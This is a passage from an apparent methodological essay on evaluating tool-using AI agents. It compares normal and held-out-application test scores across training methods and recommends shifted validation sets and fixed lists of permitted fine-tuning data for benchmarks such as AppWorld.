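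Normal-test scores give an idea of how well ID validation would work. Across the 12 training methods in Fang and colleagues' main comparison for Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between normal and challenge test scores is only 0.43. Adding RFT, which they report separately and which did worst on both tests, raises it to 0.56. MatchTIR, which rewards an agent for reproducing a reference sequence of calls, scored 4.6 points higher than another method, LOOP, on the normal test but 8.9 points lower on the challenge test. Fang and colleagues argue that rewards like MatchTIR's discourage the trial and error that unfamiliar applications require. Some of the disagreement between the tests is noise, since a score on 168 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points even if the tasks are independent.

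A developer could make a shifted validation set by removing every training task that uses one application, such as Spotify, and validating on those tasks. But with only 90 training tasks, the developer can't easily spare them. A shifted validation set would be easier to make with *Trace2World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate apps through their screens. It covers 50 applications and keeps ten of them out of the agent's training, with 176 test tasks that use those ten. A designer could assign five of the ten to validation and five to the test.

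Pretrained models have surely read about Gmail, so the challenge test shows whether training on some applications helps with others, but not whether a model can use a kind of application it has never encountered. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky make the same distinction for COGS. They say that holding words out only from the fine-tuning data tests adaptation to a particular dataset.

Even the limited claim depends on everyone using the same fine-tuning data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that adding examples of equivalent combinations of operations to the fine-tuning set significantly improved program output prediction on an existing coding benchmark. On AppWorld, a developer who wrote a few hundred Gmail tasks for training would remove much of the shift without using the test set. The rules should therefore list the permitted fine-tuning data, and developers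 who use anything else should report their results separately.
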